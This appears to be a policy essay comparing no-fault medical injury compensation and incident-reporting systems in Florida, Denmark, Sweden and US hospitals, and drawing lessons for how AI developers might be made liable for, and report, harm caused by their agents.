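Virginia created a no-fault fund in 1987, and Florida did the same in 1988, because obstetricians were finding malpractice insurance expensive or hard to get. Florida was responding to steeply rising premiums, according to NICA's *Report of the Florida Birth-Related Neurological Injury Compensation Association* (2021). NICA, which runs Florida's fund, describes the injuries it covers as "uninsurable", because a single child may need a lifetime of care.

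Florida's fund covers only a small group of children. The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Birth-Related Neurological Injury Compensation Association* (2021) sets out the rules. Oxygen deprivation or physical injury during labor, delivery or resuscitation in a hospital must have damaged the baby's brain or spinal cord, leaving the child permanently and substantially impaired, both mentally and physically. A single baby must have weighed at least 2,500 grams at birth, and a twin at least 2,000. The fund does not cover genetic conditions.

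Parents file a petition with an administrative law judge, who decides whether the fund covers the injury. They cannot sue until the judge decides, and if the fund covers the injury, they cannot sue at all. The fund then pays for necessary care that neither insurance nor a government program covers.

The money comes from flat fees. At the time of the audit, a doctor who chose to participate paid $5,000 a year, and most hospitals paid $50 for each baby born there. Nearly every other doctor licensed in Florida had to pay $250 a year, including those who never deliver babies.

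Virginia and Florida required regulators to review the care behind each claim, rather than relying on the levy to keep doctors careful. In Florida, under a part of the law headed "medical disciplinary review", the Department of Health receives the parents' petition and decides whether the doctor's conduct calls for discipline. Another agency examines the hospital. Because a Florida family can start the review itself, doctors can't keep a case from the authorities by not helping with the claim, as they could under New Zealand's old rules.

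Parents filed 98 petitions between July 2019 and April 2021, or about one a week, which should have been a manageable workload. But when the state investigated the fund in 2021, it concentrated on money and service. In April, after an investigative report about the program, Florida's chief financial officer, Jimmy Patronis, promised that the state "can and will do better" for the families (Miami Herald, *Florida plans audit of program that blocks parents of brain-damaged newborns*, 2021). Patronis asked the state insurance regulator to audit the fund. Murphy (2021), a deputy commissioner at the regulator, told legislators that the audit examined how the fund had handled claims and whether it had paid for necessary care.

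None of the seven findings in the Auditor General's separate audit dealt with whether regulators had reviewed the doctors' care, or how often a review had led to discipline. The audit found that doctors who did not participate in the fund owed it $14.4 million in unpaid levies, though NICA put the amount closer to $8.4 million. It also found that NICA could not reliably track the benefits it had refused. Of the 43 people who said whether NICA had adequately explained its decision on a special request, 18 were dissatisfied. Another finding concerned two staff holiday lunches that cost $363 and $421.

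This omission is serious because disciplinary review was supposed to replace part of what lawsuits had done. If nobody publishes the number of reviews and their results, parents can't tell whether careless doctors face any consequences, and doctors have little reason to expect them.

The legislature's 2021 reforms also mainly concerned the families. Florida Legislature's *An act relating to the Florida Birth-Related Neurological Injury Compensation Plan* (2021) raised the maximum award to parents from $100,000 to $250,000, including for families already in the program, and the death benefit from $10,000 to $50,000. It added a parent and an advocate for children with disabilities to the board, where four of the five members had represented doctors, hospitals or insurers. It also ordered an audit at least every three years and required NICA to protect the children's best interests.

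An earlier version of the bill would have done more about safety by requiring Florida's Department of Health to review all claims involving the same doctor if there was more than one. Such a review might have revealed a pattern, as the claims about Dr X did in New Zealand. The administrator of an AI fund could look for similar patterns across claims about the same model, if the law required it to record which model each claim involved.

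### Why companies may behave differently

The medical studies probably disagree partly because doctors understood some protections more clearly than others. A military doctor can easily find out that a patient on active duty cannot sue. A cap lowers the cost of an unlikely event that insurance would cover anyway. Sage and Underhill note that doctors' beliefs about lawsuits come more from rumors and anecdotes than from evidence, and that their understanding of the law changes little when the law changes. This may explain why studies of individual states found no change in diagnostic testing after legislators capped damages or made negligence harder to prove, while complete immunity coincided with a large fall.

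The outcome a study measures also matters. Researchers can easily count tests, and doctors can order fewer of them as soon as liability falls. A decline in safety may take years to appear in the records, and doctors have reasons besides lawsuits to prevent it.

Unlike an individual doctor, an AI developer has lawyers who notice when the law changes, and it may have to pay large claims from its own funds. Sage and Underhill argue that even in medicine, making organizations liable would probably improve safety more than making individual doctors liable, because most serious errors result from how a hospital works. If so, doctors' weak response to caps probably understates how strongly a company would respond to a bar on suing.

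The military study's result may not apply to AI developers, even though the study concerns testing. Doctors looked for fewer problems when patients couldn't sue, but they were looking for diseases they hadn't caused. If a scan finds a tumor, the doctor can treat it, and if it finds nothing, the result is useful evidence that the doctor was careful. Somebody else usually pays for the scan. Liability therefore gives doctors a strong reason to test, sometimes more than patients need.

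A developer pays to look for faults in its own product, and the results may become evidence against it, like the memo in Ruth's case. A bar on suing would remove that risk, but it would also remove the penalty for failing to test. The military study measured only the effect of losing the penalty, so a developer under such a bar could end up testing either more or less.

A hospital that searches its own records for mistakes is a closer match to an AI developer that tests its own models, because both may uncover evidence against themselves. Sage and Underhill think hospitals are well placed to tell patients promptly about mistakes and learn from them. Some American hospitals now disclose errors without being asked and offer compensation.

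## Patient insurance and error reporting in Denmark and Sweden

Danish hospital staff must report their own mistakes, and the law forbids employers, regulators and courts to punish them for what they report. A separate scheme pays injured patients without proof of negligence, and a third system handles complaints and discipline. Sweden pays patients in much the same way. Denmark had paid patients without proof of fault for about a decade before its reporting law took effect in 2004, so those years give some idea of how no-fault compensation alone affects reporting.

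### Payment for avoidable injuries

Sweden has had patient insurance since 1975. It began as a voluntary scheme, which a statute replaced in 1997 (Johansson 2010, *The Swedish system for compensation of patient injuries*).

The main Swedish test is whether the injury was avoidable. *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty are filed*, a study of 1,998 hip replacement patients, sets out the statute's rules. Patients receive compensation if staff could probably have prevented the injury by carrying out the procedure differently, or if, with hindsight, another available procedure would have met their needs at less risk. The standard is the care an experienced specialist in the field would have given. The statute also covers wrong or late diagnoses, infections passed on during treatment, and faulty equipment.

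Patienterstatningen's *Danish Act on the Right to Complain and Receive Compensation*, a translation from the association that decides Danish claims, lists four main grounds for payment:

- An experienced specialist would have acted differently, and the patient would have escaped the injury.
- Equipment failed.
- With hindsight, a different and equally effective treatment would have avoided the injury.
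- The patient suffered an infection or other complication worse than a patient should have to tolerate, considering its severity and rarity and how ill the patient already was.

The specialist rule sets a higher standard than negligence law. A junior doctor who takes reasonable care isn't negligent, but the patient is still compensated if an experienced specialist would have caught the problem.

Suppose a Danish woman sees a chiropractor about a sore neck and has a stroke soon after he manipulates her neck. If he learns of an injury that would entitle her to compensation, he must tell her and, if necessary, help her file a claim. Patienterstatningen can demand his records, and he has 30 days to supply them. If he refuses, he risks a fine.

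The association's staff first ask whether an experienced chiropractor would have acted differently, for example because the patient had described symptoms that made the treatment unsafe. If the chiropractor did everything right, they apply the rule on rare and severe complications. They may still pay the patient under this rule because a stroke is much more serious than the neck pain she came in with. *Compensation claims for chiropractic in Denmark and Norway 2004–2012* uses the same example and notes that she may receive money even if nobody can establish that the manipulation caused the stroke. That is more generous than the statute's wording, which requires that the treatment probably caused the injury.

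Ordinary Danish damages law determines the woman's compensation, minus a small deductible, and the region where the chiropractor practices pays it. She can't sue him for the same loss, and the region can recover the money from him only if he was grossly negligent or caused the injury on purpose. If the association refuses her claim, she can go to an appeals board and then to court. Under the Swedish rules, she might get nothing if he did everything right, unless a safer treatment would have worked equally well.

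Denmark's bar on suing doesn't protect manufacturers, because patients keep their rights under product liability law. A Danish patient injured by defective diagnostic software could probably still sue the company that made it.

### Who gets paid, and who pays

Danes filed 16,621 claims over treatment injuries in 2025, 54% more than in 2021, according to Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026). Some of the increase came from dental claims, which first appear in the figures in 2024. Patienterstatningen accepted 25% of the claims it decided and awarded DKK 899 million. In Sweden, Löf, an insurer owned by the country's 21 regions, reports 22,818 claims for the same year (Löf, 2026). Just over 40% of the claims it decided led to payment, and it paid out just under SEK 740 million.

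Compensation in Denmark depends more on the quality of care than the term "no fault" suggests. Outside psychiatry, 71% of the claims accepted in 2025 fell under the specialist rule and 27% under the rule for rare complications. The hindsight rule about other treatments accounted for only six claims. So most payments involve a judgment that somebody could have done better, as they often did in New Zealand before 2005. But New Zealand reported every finding of error to the Medical Council, and Danish law has no general rule requiring such reports.

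Danish regions pay for injuries in their own hospitals, and the law doesn't require them to insure against the cost. A region therefore pays more when it injures more patients, unlike a New Zealand hospital. The doctor or nurse who has to admit a mistake normally has no money at stake. A legislature could likewise charge an AI developer for harm while protecting the engineer who reports it.

### The 2004 reporting law

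After ten years of no-fault compensation, Danish authorities still lacked a good picture of medical errors. Patients' complaints were one of their most important ways of learning about them, according to the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen. In 2001 researchers examined 1,097 patient records and found that treatment had harmed 9% of hospital patients, who stayed an average of seven extra days as a result. They judged 40% of the incidents preventable.

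*The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) describes how the new Danish Society for Patient Safety (Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed) brought hospital owners, health workers, patient groups and industry together to design a national reporting system. Researchers asked doctors and nurses what kind of system they would accept, and recommended one that was strictly confidential, used only for learning, and separate from discipline. Parliament passed the reporting law unanimously in June 2003.

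A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug must report it, and so must a colleague who sees it happen, even if someone corrects the mistake before it does any harm. The region that owns the hospital receives the report and must analyze it and try to prevent a repeat. The region then sends an anonymized version to a national database. Staff may report anonymously, but in the early years most gave their names, which allowed the region to ask them for details.

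Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2025), a bill from the health ministry, explains that a report may not be grounds for a disciplinary investigation by an employer, action by the regulator, or a criminal penalty. This protects the person who reports and any health professional the report names. Only people who handle incidents in the same region or municipality may learn who they are. In England, by contrast, the Francis inquiry proposed making it a crime to mislead patients or regulators about such incidents, according to The Health Foundation.

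The protection doesn't excuse the mistake itself. If the patient complains, the authorities can investigate the nurse but can't see the report. Patienterstatningen can't see it either, despite its broad power to demand records.

| | Compensation | Complaints and discipline | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts the process | The patient, sometimes with help from staff | The patient or a regulator | Staff, who must report, or patients and relatives, who may |
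| Main question | Was the injury avoidable, or too severe and rare to tolerate? | Did the clinic or professional provide proper care? | How can the hospital prevent a repeat? |
| Consequence for the professional | Normally none | Possible sanctions | None because of the report |

Since January 2025, Danish complaints about treatment have by default been made against the hospital or clinic rather than individuals, so fewer cases reach the disciplinary board, Sundhedsvæsenets Disciplinærnævn.

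### What changed after 2004

Officials expected about 3,000 reports in the first year and received 5,740. In 2025, Odense University Hospital alone recorded 4,452 outside its psychiatric departments, even after a fall of 7.2%, according to OUH's *Årsrapport for patientsikkerhed 2025*. This growth doesn't prove that staff became more open, because the duty to report expanded to all types of incidents in 2006 and to family doctors, pharmacies and municipal care in 2010.

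Comparing reporting before and after the law is also hard because Denmark had no national database before 2004, and Copenhagen's hospital group had started its own only in 2002. Parliament created the database, the duty to report and the protection for those who report together, so any of them could explain the reports that followed. In the preceding decade, however, patients could not sue over injuries the scheme covered and hospitals were free to build reporting systems, yet complaints remained a main source of information. No-fault compensation may have made doctors more willing to accept a reporting law, but it was evidently not a substitute for one.

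Most incidents probably still go unreported. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that only 4% reach the national database. Staff leave incidents unreported partly because they are busy or tired and the forms are difficult.

### Too many reports

The database filled up with trivial incidents even though the reporting rate was low. A Danish television program showed staff at a nursing center spending 20 minutes reporting that someone had dropped a pill on the floor. In 2015, the national audit agency found that officials had to review reports manually and could handle only a limited share of them.

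The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* (2016) criticised the bureaucracy in a system that the society had helped create. It recommended that staff report only serious incidents, new kinds of problems and cases that offered a lesson, and estimated that this would cut reports by about 80% in hospitals and 90% in municipalities.

The authorities gradually narrowed the duty to report incidents. From 2019 municipal staff could record two types of incidents on paper and submit them monthly, and in 2020 more than 100 clinical units tested a revised duty, according to Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed's *DPSD ændringer 2015 2023* (2024). Since 2023 staff have had to report incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm or death, and any others they think could help improve safety. AI companies that had to report every odd action by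 an agent would soon face the same problem, and a similar threshold might help.

In 2024 the Danish government tried to abolish the duty to report errors, the protection for those who report and the database, because it wanted to cut 1,000 state jobs (Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed, *Årsberetning 2024*, 2025). The society's board, which includes regions, unions and patient groups, called the proposal completely unacceptable as it stood (Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed, *Høringssvar om UTH i sundhedsvæsenet*, 2024). The nurses' union agreed that health workers had too much paperwork but warned that patients would be less safe (Dansk Sygeplejeråd, *Høringssvar til udkast vedr. forslag om ophør af pligten til rapportering*).

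In October 2024 the ministry agreed to let the regions take over the database from May 2025, and parliament (Folketinget) later passed the necessary law, *Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven*. The duty to report errors and the protection for people who report them remained in place. But the regions own the public hospitals, so they now run the national database of their own hospitals' errors. The state regulator still receives anonymized reports, which it uses to choose topics for inspections and guidance.

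### Did the reports make patients safer?

Reports led the hospital group in Copenhagen to make several changes. It received 12 reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, about one for every 32,000 operations. In five of these cases, staff caught the mistake before the first cut. In May 2005 the group introduced a checking procedure in all its surgical departments. After 56 reports and one detailed investigation involving infusion pumps, it redistributed the pumps so that each department used only one type. It also replaced drugs that looked alike. After investigating 27 inpatient suicides, it changed how staff assessed suicide risk.

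These were sensible responses, but Lundgaard and colleagues give no figures on whether injuries fell afterward. They considered the national results disappointing. The health board had produced newsletters, six alerts and few specific recommendations, and the law didn't say what it had to deliver. For *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and interviewed key people, and found no evidence that the law had improved safety despite its considerable cost. The Danish Society for Patient Safety insisted in 2016 that the system had "without doubt" helped, but the system was the society's own idea.

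In Sweden, Löf helps run safety projects as well as paying claims. From 2015 to 2025, claims rose by 46% relative to the number of hospital stays and specialist visits, but Löf found no matching rise in avoidable injuries in other data. It thinks claims rose because more people know they can claim and claiming has become easier.

Löf also reports that average payments have fallen, which it takes as a sign of milder injuries. It says the fall is clearest where it has long run safety projects, mainly in obstetrics and gynecology, surgery and orthopedics, but its figures show falls at least as large in two other areas. After inflation, the average payment fell by 30% in obstetrics and gynecology, 33% in surgery and 23% in orthopedics between 2017 and 2025, compared with 33% in internal medicine and 46% in dentistry. A growing number of small claims would also lower the average, even if serious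 injuries were no rarer. But it can't explain why total payments in surgery fell by about 30%, so some of the improvement may be real.

Claims data also leave out most injuries. Only 8% of the major preventable injuries in the Swedish hip replacement study led to a claim, although patients didn't need to prove negligence.

### Who notices a dangerous doctor?

Barring the use of error reports for discipline could hide a doctor who makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a surgeon's colleagues report three similar errors in a year. The staff who analyze the reports may notice the pattern, but the hospital can't use the reports to discipline the surgeon. If the surgeon moves to another region, the new employer can't look up the old reports, because the national database contains no names.

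The Danish Society for Patient Safety answered in 2016 that managers should know from daily work how well their staff perform and shouldn't wait for incident reports. It argued that most injuries come from badly organized care, and that staff would stop reporting if their reports could lead to punishment. This is plausible, but it relies on managers noticing errors that each colleague may have seen only once.

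Compensation claims provide another way to find such a doctor. Regions and the insurers of private hospitals and clinics must inform the Danish Patient Safety Authority when they have to pay above-average compensation, and the authority can investigate. Denmark therefore uses claims, but not the confidential reports, to alert the regulator, much as New Zealand used claims in the case of Dr X. This works only if patients claim. Keeping incident reports separate from claims also stops Patienterstatningen from comparing the two, whereas investigators in Ontario compared doctors' reports with workers' claims.

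An AI incident database could avoid part of this problem. Danish reports reached the national level without the names of patients or staff, but still identified the hospital and department. An AI database could likewise leave out the engineer's name but keep the model's name.

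## US hospitals that disclose errors and offer payment

Some American hospitals investigate their own mistakes, tell the injured patients, and offer to pay them, all under ordinary negligence law. No fund pays the patients, and nothing like Denmark's reporting law keeps them from suing. The hospitals' experience therefore shows how much disclosure is possible without a no-fault scheme.

Many hospitals have feared that disclosing errors would bring lawsuits. For *Hospital disclosure practices* (2003), Lamb, Studdert and Bohmer surveyed hospital risk managers, who handle injuries and claims, in early 2002. More than half said they would always disclose a death or serious injury. But when given specific cases, they were much less willing to disclose preventable harm than equally severe harm that the hospital couldn't have prevented. This reluctance was twice as likely at hospitals with major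 concerns about malpractice suits. The pattern fits the idea that liability discourages disclosure, since preventable harm is the kind patients can sue over, though hospitals with these concerns may also differ from others in ways that affect disclosure.

### From report to offer

In July 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a different approach, now usually called a communication-and-resolution program. If a nurse there gives a patient too much of a blood thinner and he bleeds badly, the nurse, a colleague, the patient or his family can report it. A risk manager with clinical experience then collects the facts, keeps in touch with the family and assesses the quality of the care.

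If the hospital concludes that a mistake caused the bleeding, it admits fault to the patient, apologizes and offers compensation. If it finds no mistake, it explains why to the patient and will defend itself in court if necessary. It also passes its findings to its safety staff, who might change how nurses check doses. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that before 2001 the hospital typically sent a claim to a defense lawyer, and a committee later decided whether to settle.

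The hospital pays only if it was at fault. A patient who suffers a rare and severe complication of good care gets an explanation but no money, though Danish patient insurance might pay him. A patient can reject the hospital's conclusion or its offer and sue. If he accepts an offer, he normally has to give up his claim, as in other settlements.

Michigan usually settles in the hospital's name, so the doctors and nurses involved rarely appear in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments. As in Denmark, the organization pays for the mistake, and staff have less to lose by admitting it. Kachalia and colleagues warn that doctors may be less willing to settle in programs that don't settle in the hospital's name.

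### Fewer lawsuits in Michigan

Kachalia and colleagues examined 1,131 claims that reached Michigan's risk managers between July 1995 and September 2007:

| | Before the program | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims each month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits each month, per 100,000 visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
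| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid each year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

The first two rows leave out the period before February 2003, when the hospital was still introducing the program. Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue, and legal costs fell by 61%. Most of the improvement came from lawsuits, while claims that patients settled or dropped without suing did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

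The Michigan study had no comparison hospital, so it doesn't prove that the program caused the improvement. State reforms that began in 1994 had capped noneconomic damages and required six months' notice before a suit, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan from 2000 to 2007. The hospital's costs for 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below its actuaries' forecast, but the forecast could have been too high. One of the study's authors worked in the department that ran the program.

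Unusually, the University of Michigan employs nearly all the doctors at its hospitals and insures them through its own company, so it keeps whatever it saves by settling early. At a hospital where each doctor has a separate insurer, the insurers would have to agree on who was at fault and who should pay before anyone could make an offer. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if the user and the supplier of the booking software shared the blame for Ruth's deleted appointment.

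Staff filed 2,660 incident reports with the hospital's risk managers in fiscal year 2001, the last before the program began, and 15,650 in 2008. Kachalia and colleagues had thought that linking the reporting system to disclosure might discourage staff from using it, but evidently it did not. Reports were already rising before the program, though, from 360 in 1998, and the largest proportional jump after 2001 came in 2005, when they doubled in a year. That looks more like the effect of a particular change, such as an easier form, than of staff gradually becoming less afraid to report.

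### Attempts to repeat the result

The University of Illinois runs a similar program, Seven Pillars, at its medical center in Chicago. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, funded an extension of the program and an independent evaluation. Incident reports rose by 52%, while claims fell by about 42% and lawsuits by 47%. The average time to close a claim fell from 4 years to 2.4. The evaluators considered the research design relatively strong because the program had started four years before the grant and the researchers could follow many outcomes over time.

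In the Illinois program's first two years, staff filed more than 2,000 reports, which led to more than 100 investigations and nearly 200 specific improvements, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *More Hospitals Begin to Apply Lessons from Seven Pillars Process*. The hospital made 20 full disclosures of unreasonable care that had harmed a patient, or about one for every 100 reports. If staff had reported only injuries that might lead to a payment, the hospital would have missed many of the problems it fixed.

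Other hospitals found the program harder to run. Ten hospitals tried to copy Seven Pillars, but they struggled without extra staff and didn't produce enough data to show whether it worked. Five large teaching hospitals in New York City recorded 125 cases under a similar program. They documented an initial disclosure in 79% of the cases, but had more trouble apologizing and paying. Twenty of the cases became claims or lawsuits within 12 to 15 months of going through the program. Substandard care had caused the injury in 11 of them, but the hospitals had offered compensation in only three.

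Massachusetts provides better evidence, because researchers could compare hospitals there. In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues first looked at what happened to individual patients under a program at two academic medical centers and two of their community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. Only 5% of the events the program handled led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 nationally for patients who won malpractice suits in 2015, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because patients with the worst injuries are probably more likely to sue and win.

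The hospitals reviewed 989 events, and about 90 of them (9%) met the program's criteria for compensation. A no-fault scheme would probably pay for some of the other 900, so a legislature can't use the low cost of these programs to predict the cost of a no-fault fund.

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) then compared the four hospitals with similar ones that had no program. The rate of new claims fell at both community hospitals and one of the two medical centers but stayed flat at the five comparison hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. Legal defense costs improved at some of the hospitals. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital's liability record got worse after it adopted the program.

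LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) argue in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* that the statistical analysis behind this comparison had three serious flaws. The hospitals had also chosen to adopt the program, so they may have been better prepared for it than others. Together, the Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts results make it unlikely that a well-run program greatly increases a hospital's costs, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces them.

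It is even less clear whether the programs make patients safer. The review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* found 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them on communication-and-resolution programs or apology laws. None of the 17 measured patient deaths or injuries. In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue that the programs' investigations are more likely than traditional ones to reveal dangers, because they concentrate on safety and don't have to wait for a lawsuit. Boothman was also an author of the Michigan study and now works as a consultant, so he is not neutral. But the argument about delay is reasonable, because a hospital that investigates at once can fix a hazard long before a court would have heard the case.

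### Why honesty might bring more lawsuits

Supporters of disclosure argue that many patients sue because nobody will tell them what happened. As part of AHRQ's initiative, researchers at the University of Texas conducted 62 interviews about harmful events. Patients and relatives said that people sometimes sue as much to find out what went wrong and make sure someone fixes it as to get money. They could also tell the hospital details of the event that its own investigators didn't know.

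Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007), in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, tested this argument by modeling how patients would respond to disclosure. They concluded that the model did not support predictions of fewer or cheaper lawsuits, and that the more pressing question was how much litigation would increase.

Disclosure can increase the number of claims because very few injured patients sue. An estimated 2% of negligently injured patients do, so suppose a hospital negligently injures 100 patients and two of them sue. If the hospital starts telling all 100 what happened, it may persuade both of those patients not to sue, but the total will still rise if at least three of the other 98 make a claim. Some of those 98 would not otherwise have known that anyone had made a mistake.

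Apology laws provide a test of this concern. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) checked whether this happened, using eight years of claims from a large national insurer that covered about 9,000 doctors, or 90% of those in one specialty. The specialty includes both surgeons and doctors who rarely operate.

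The laws made little difference to surgeons. For the other doctors, Newswise reports that the laws didn't change the total number of claims, but made each claim 46% more likely to become a lawsuit and more than doubled the average payment. Only about 4% of all the doctors in the data faced any claim in the eight years, so the size of these effects may depend on a fairly small number of cases.

The researchers think this is because surgical mistakes are easier for patients to recognize. A patient with a sponge left inside them knows that something went wrong, but one whose illness gets worse may not know that a doctor overlooked a symptom until the doctor apologizes. McMichael told Vanderbilt University (2017) that the patient's lawyer can't use the apology in court but can use it as a reason to look for other evidence.

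Other studies of apology laws disagree. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarizes a study by Ho and Liu that found payments were about $32,000, or 13%, lower in states with such laws. The study used the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records only cases that ended in a payment. If apologies prompted many new claims for minor injuries, the average payment could fall even while doctors paid out more in total. The insurer's data include claims that led to no payment, so they are better for measuring the risk of a lawsuit, but they cover only one specialty.

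*Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020), a later study of insurance prices, found that apology laws raised doctors' premiums by 10% to 16%. Surgeons paid about $5,000 more a year, internists $1,700 and obstetricians $7,200. The increase for surgeons is puzzling because the earlier study found no substantial effect on claims against them. But that study covered only one specialty, and surgeons in other fields may make mistakes that are harder for patients to recognize.

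### Why the programs had different results

An apology law keeps a doctor's apology from being used as evidence in court, but the patient still has the injury and the bills, and now has a better idea of whom to sue. In the formula for penalties on silence, an apology raises t, the chance that someone traces the harm, while L, the cost of the claim, stays much the same. Hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs also raise t, but they try to reduce L by offering money early. When a hospital has admitted a mistake, many lawyers in Michigan now charge the patient by the hour instead of taking a share of the award, so the patient may be able to accept a smaller offer and still keep as much.

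Training may also matter, because most apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, and a doctor who goes on to explain the mistake may say something the patient can use in court. Hospitals with disclosure programs teach staff what to say and investigate the injury before admitting fault. The New York hospitals' experience suggests that it is hard for a program to succeed without offering money.

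But early offers probably can't explain all of the difference. The average cost of a lawsuit in Michigan fell by 44%. Only a few percent of negligently injured patients usually sue. If the hospital had begun to tell every such patient about the mistake, many times more people would have known they had a good claim, and payments should have become much more common. Instead, paid claims fell from 53 to 32 a year.

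Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the hospital did not disclose every error. They suggest other possible reasons: fewer injuries, patients satisfied with an honest apology, and lawyers who stopped pursuing weak cases because they believed the hospital when it denied a mistake. All of these may have contributed, but a hospital can disclose only the mistakes it knows about, and federal investigators have found that American hospitals miss many of the injuries they cause. Studdert and colleagues may therefore have been right about what would happen if hospitals told every injured patient, and the actual programs may have stayed affordable because they found and disclosed only some injuries.

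An AI developer might be able to find a larger share of the harm it causes than a hospital can, because it can search its agents' logs, as Anthropic did to look for break-ins. If the search found thousands of people like Ruth who didn't know they had a claim, voluntary disclosure could cost far more than Michigan's experience suggests.

### A federal privilege for safety data

Congress has given hospitals stronger protection for some of their own safety analysis than apology laws give doctors. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can voluntarily send information about errors to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally approved outside body. AHRQ oversees these organizations, which combine reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back recommendations, according to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012),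 a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

The Act makes the material that a hospital prepares for such an organization privileged and confidential. A patient who sues generally can't obtain it in discovery or use it at trial, and a regulator generally can't use it to discipline a doctor. The Act makes narrow exceptions, including one for some criminal cases. The hospital must also keep the material confidential and may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

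The privilege covers the analysis but not the facts of the patient's care. The patient can still get his medical records and question the nurse who gave him the wrong dose. The Act also doesn't protect records that the hospital keeps for other purposes, so the hospital can't hide an ordinary document by sending a copy to a Patient Safety Organization. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over which records are privileged, especially when state law also requires the hospital to report the event.

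Under a similar law for AI developers, Ruth probably could not obtain the engineer's memo if the engineer had written it for an approved safety organization, but she could still demand the agent's logs and routine test results. The developer could share its analysis with competitors through the organization without giving plaintiffs a new document. Such a law would go further than California's reporting law, which keeps incident reports from the public but not from plaintiffs.

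The privilege would leave the developer liable for harm, but people who sued could not obtain some of the best evidence of what the company knew. A developer might also arrange its testing so that as much as possible counted as preparation for the safety organization. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the extra testing and sharing the privilege encouraged were worth the cases that people like Ruth would lose.

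### The injuries hospitals miss

Confidential reporting is useful only if staff notice and report the injury. For its 2012 report, HHS OIG asked doctors to identify injuries in the records of patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. It then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded those injuries. All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system, but the systems had recorded only 40 of the 293 injuries, or about 14%, and only two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

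Hospital administrators told the inspectors why staff had probably not reported the rest:

- For 62% of all events, staff had not regarded the injury as something to report. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the injury was a known side effect or very common.
- For another 25%, it was a kind of injury that staff usually did report. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would do it.

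This list does not include fear of lawsuits, though administrators may not know, or want to say, that their staff are afraid. Staff were good at reporting events they had learned to recognize. They reported every patient who fell, but only one of 17 catheter-related injuries. None of the hospitals where the inspectors interviewed administrators had a list of events that staff must report. An AI developer's engineers could similarly overlook harmful behavior if it resembled the ordinary errors they saw every day.

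The hospitals did not follow up on every report, either. They investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after five.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals were still missing about half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and that inspectors could not tell whether another 16% had been recorded. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

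So the share that hospitals captured rose from 14% to at least 35% in ten years. The federal rules implementing the 2005 Act's privilege took effect in January 2009, between the two samples, so the privilege might have helped. But the earlier study counted only events in incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance, so some of the apparent improvement may come from that change in method.

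Hospitals also failed to pass on events that they knew about. A companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, looked at 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, but they reported only five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. These 2018 numbers are small, but they cast doubt on HHS OIG's 2012 conclusion, described in *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, that hospitals reported few events to states mainly because they failed to identify them.

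In its 2025 report, HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) make sure hospital inspections prioritize checking whether hospitals track harm and act on it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it in November 2025 even though CMS had not carried it out. CMS and AHRQ did agree to work on common definitions of harm, which would make it harder for a hospital to miss injuries by defining harm narrowly.

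## Proposals for no-fault compensation of AI harm

No government has tried a compensation fund for AI harm, so the best way to judge the proposals is to compare them with existing schemes for injuries from vaccines, accidents, work and medical treatment. The idea predates AI agents. In 2019 Yoshikawa proposed universal no-fault social insurance for personal injuries from AI. Around the same time, Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi proposed a guarantee fund, partly paid for by the industry, for harm that nobody could have foreseen and for which courts would therefore struggle to hold anyone liable.

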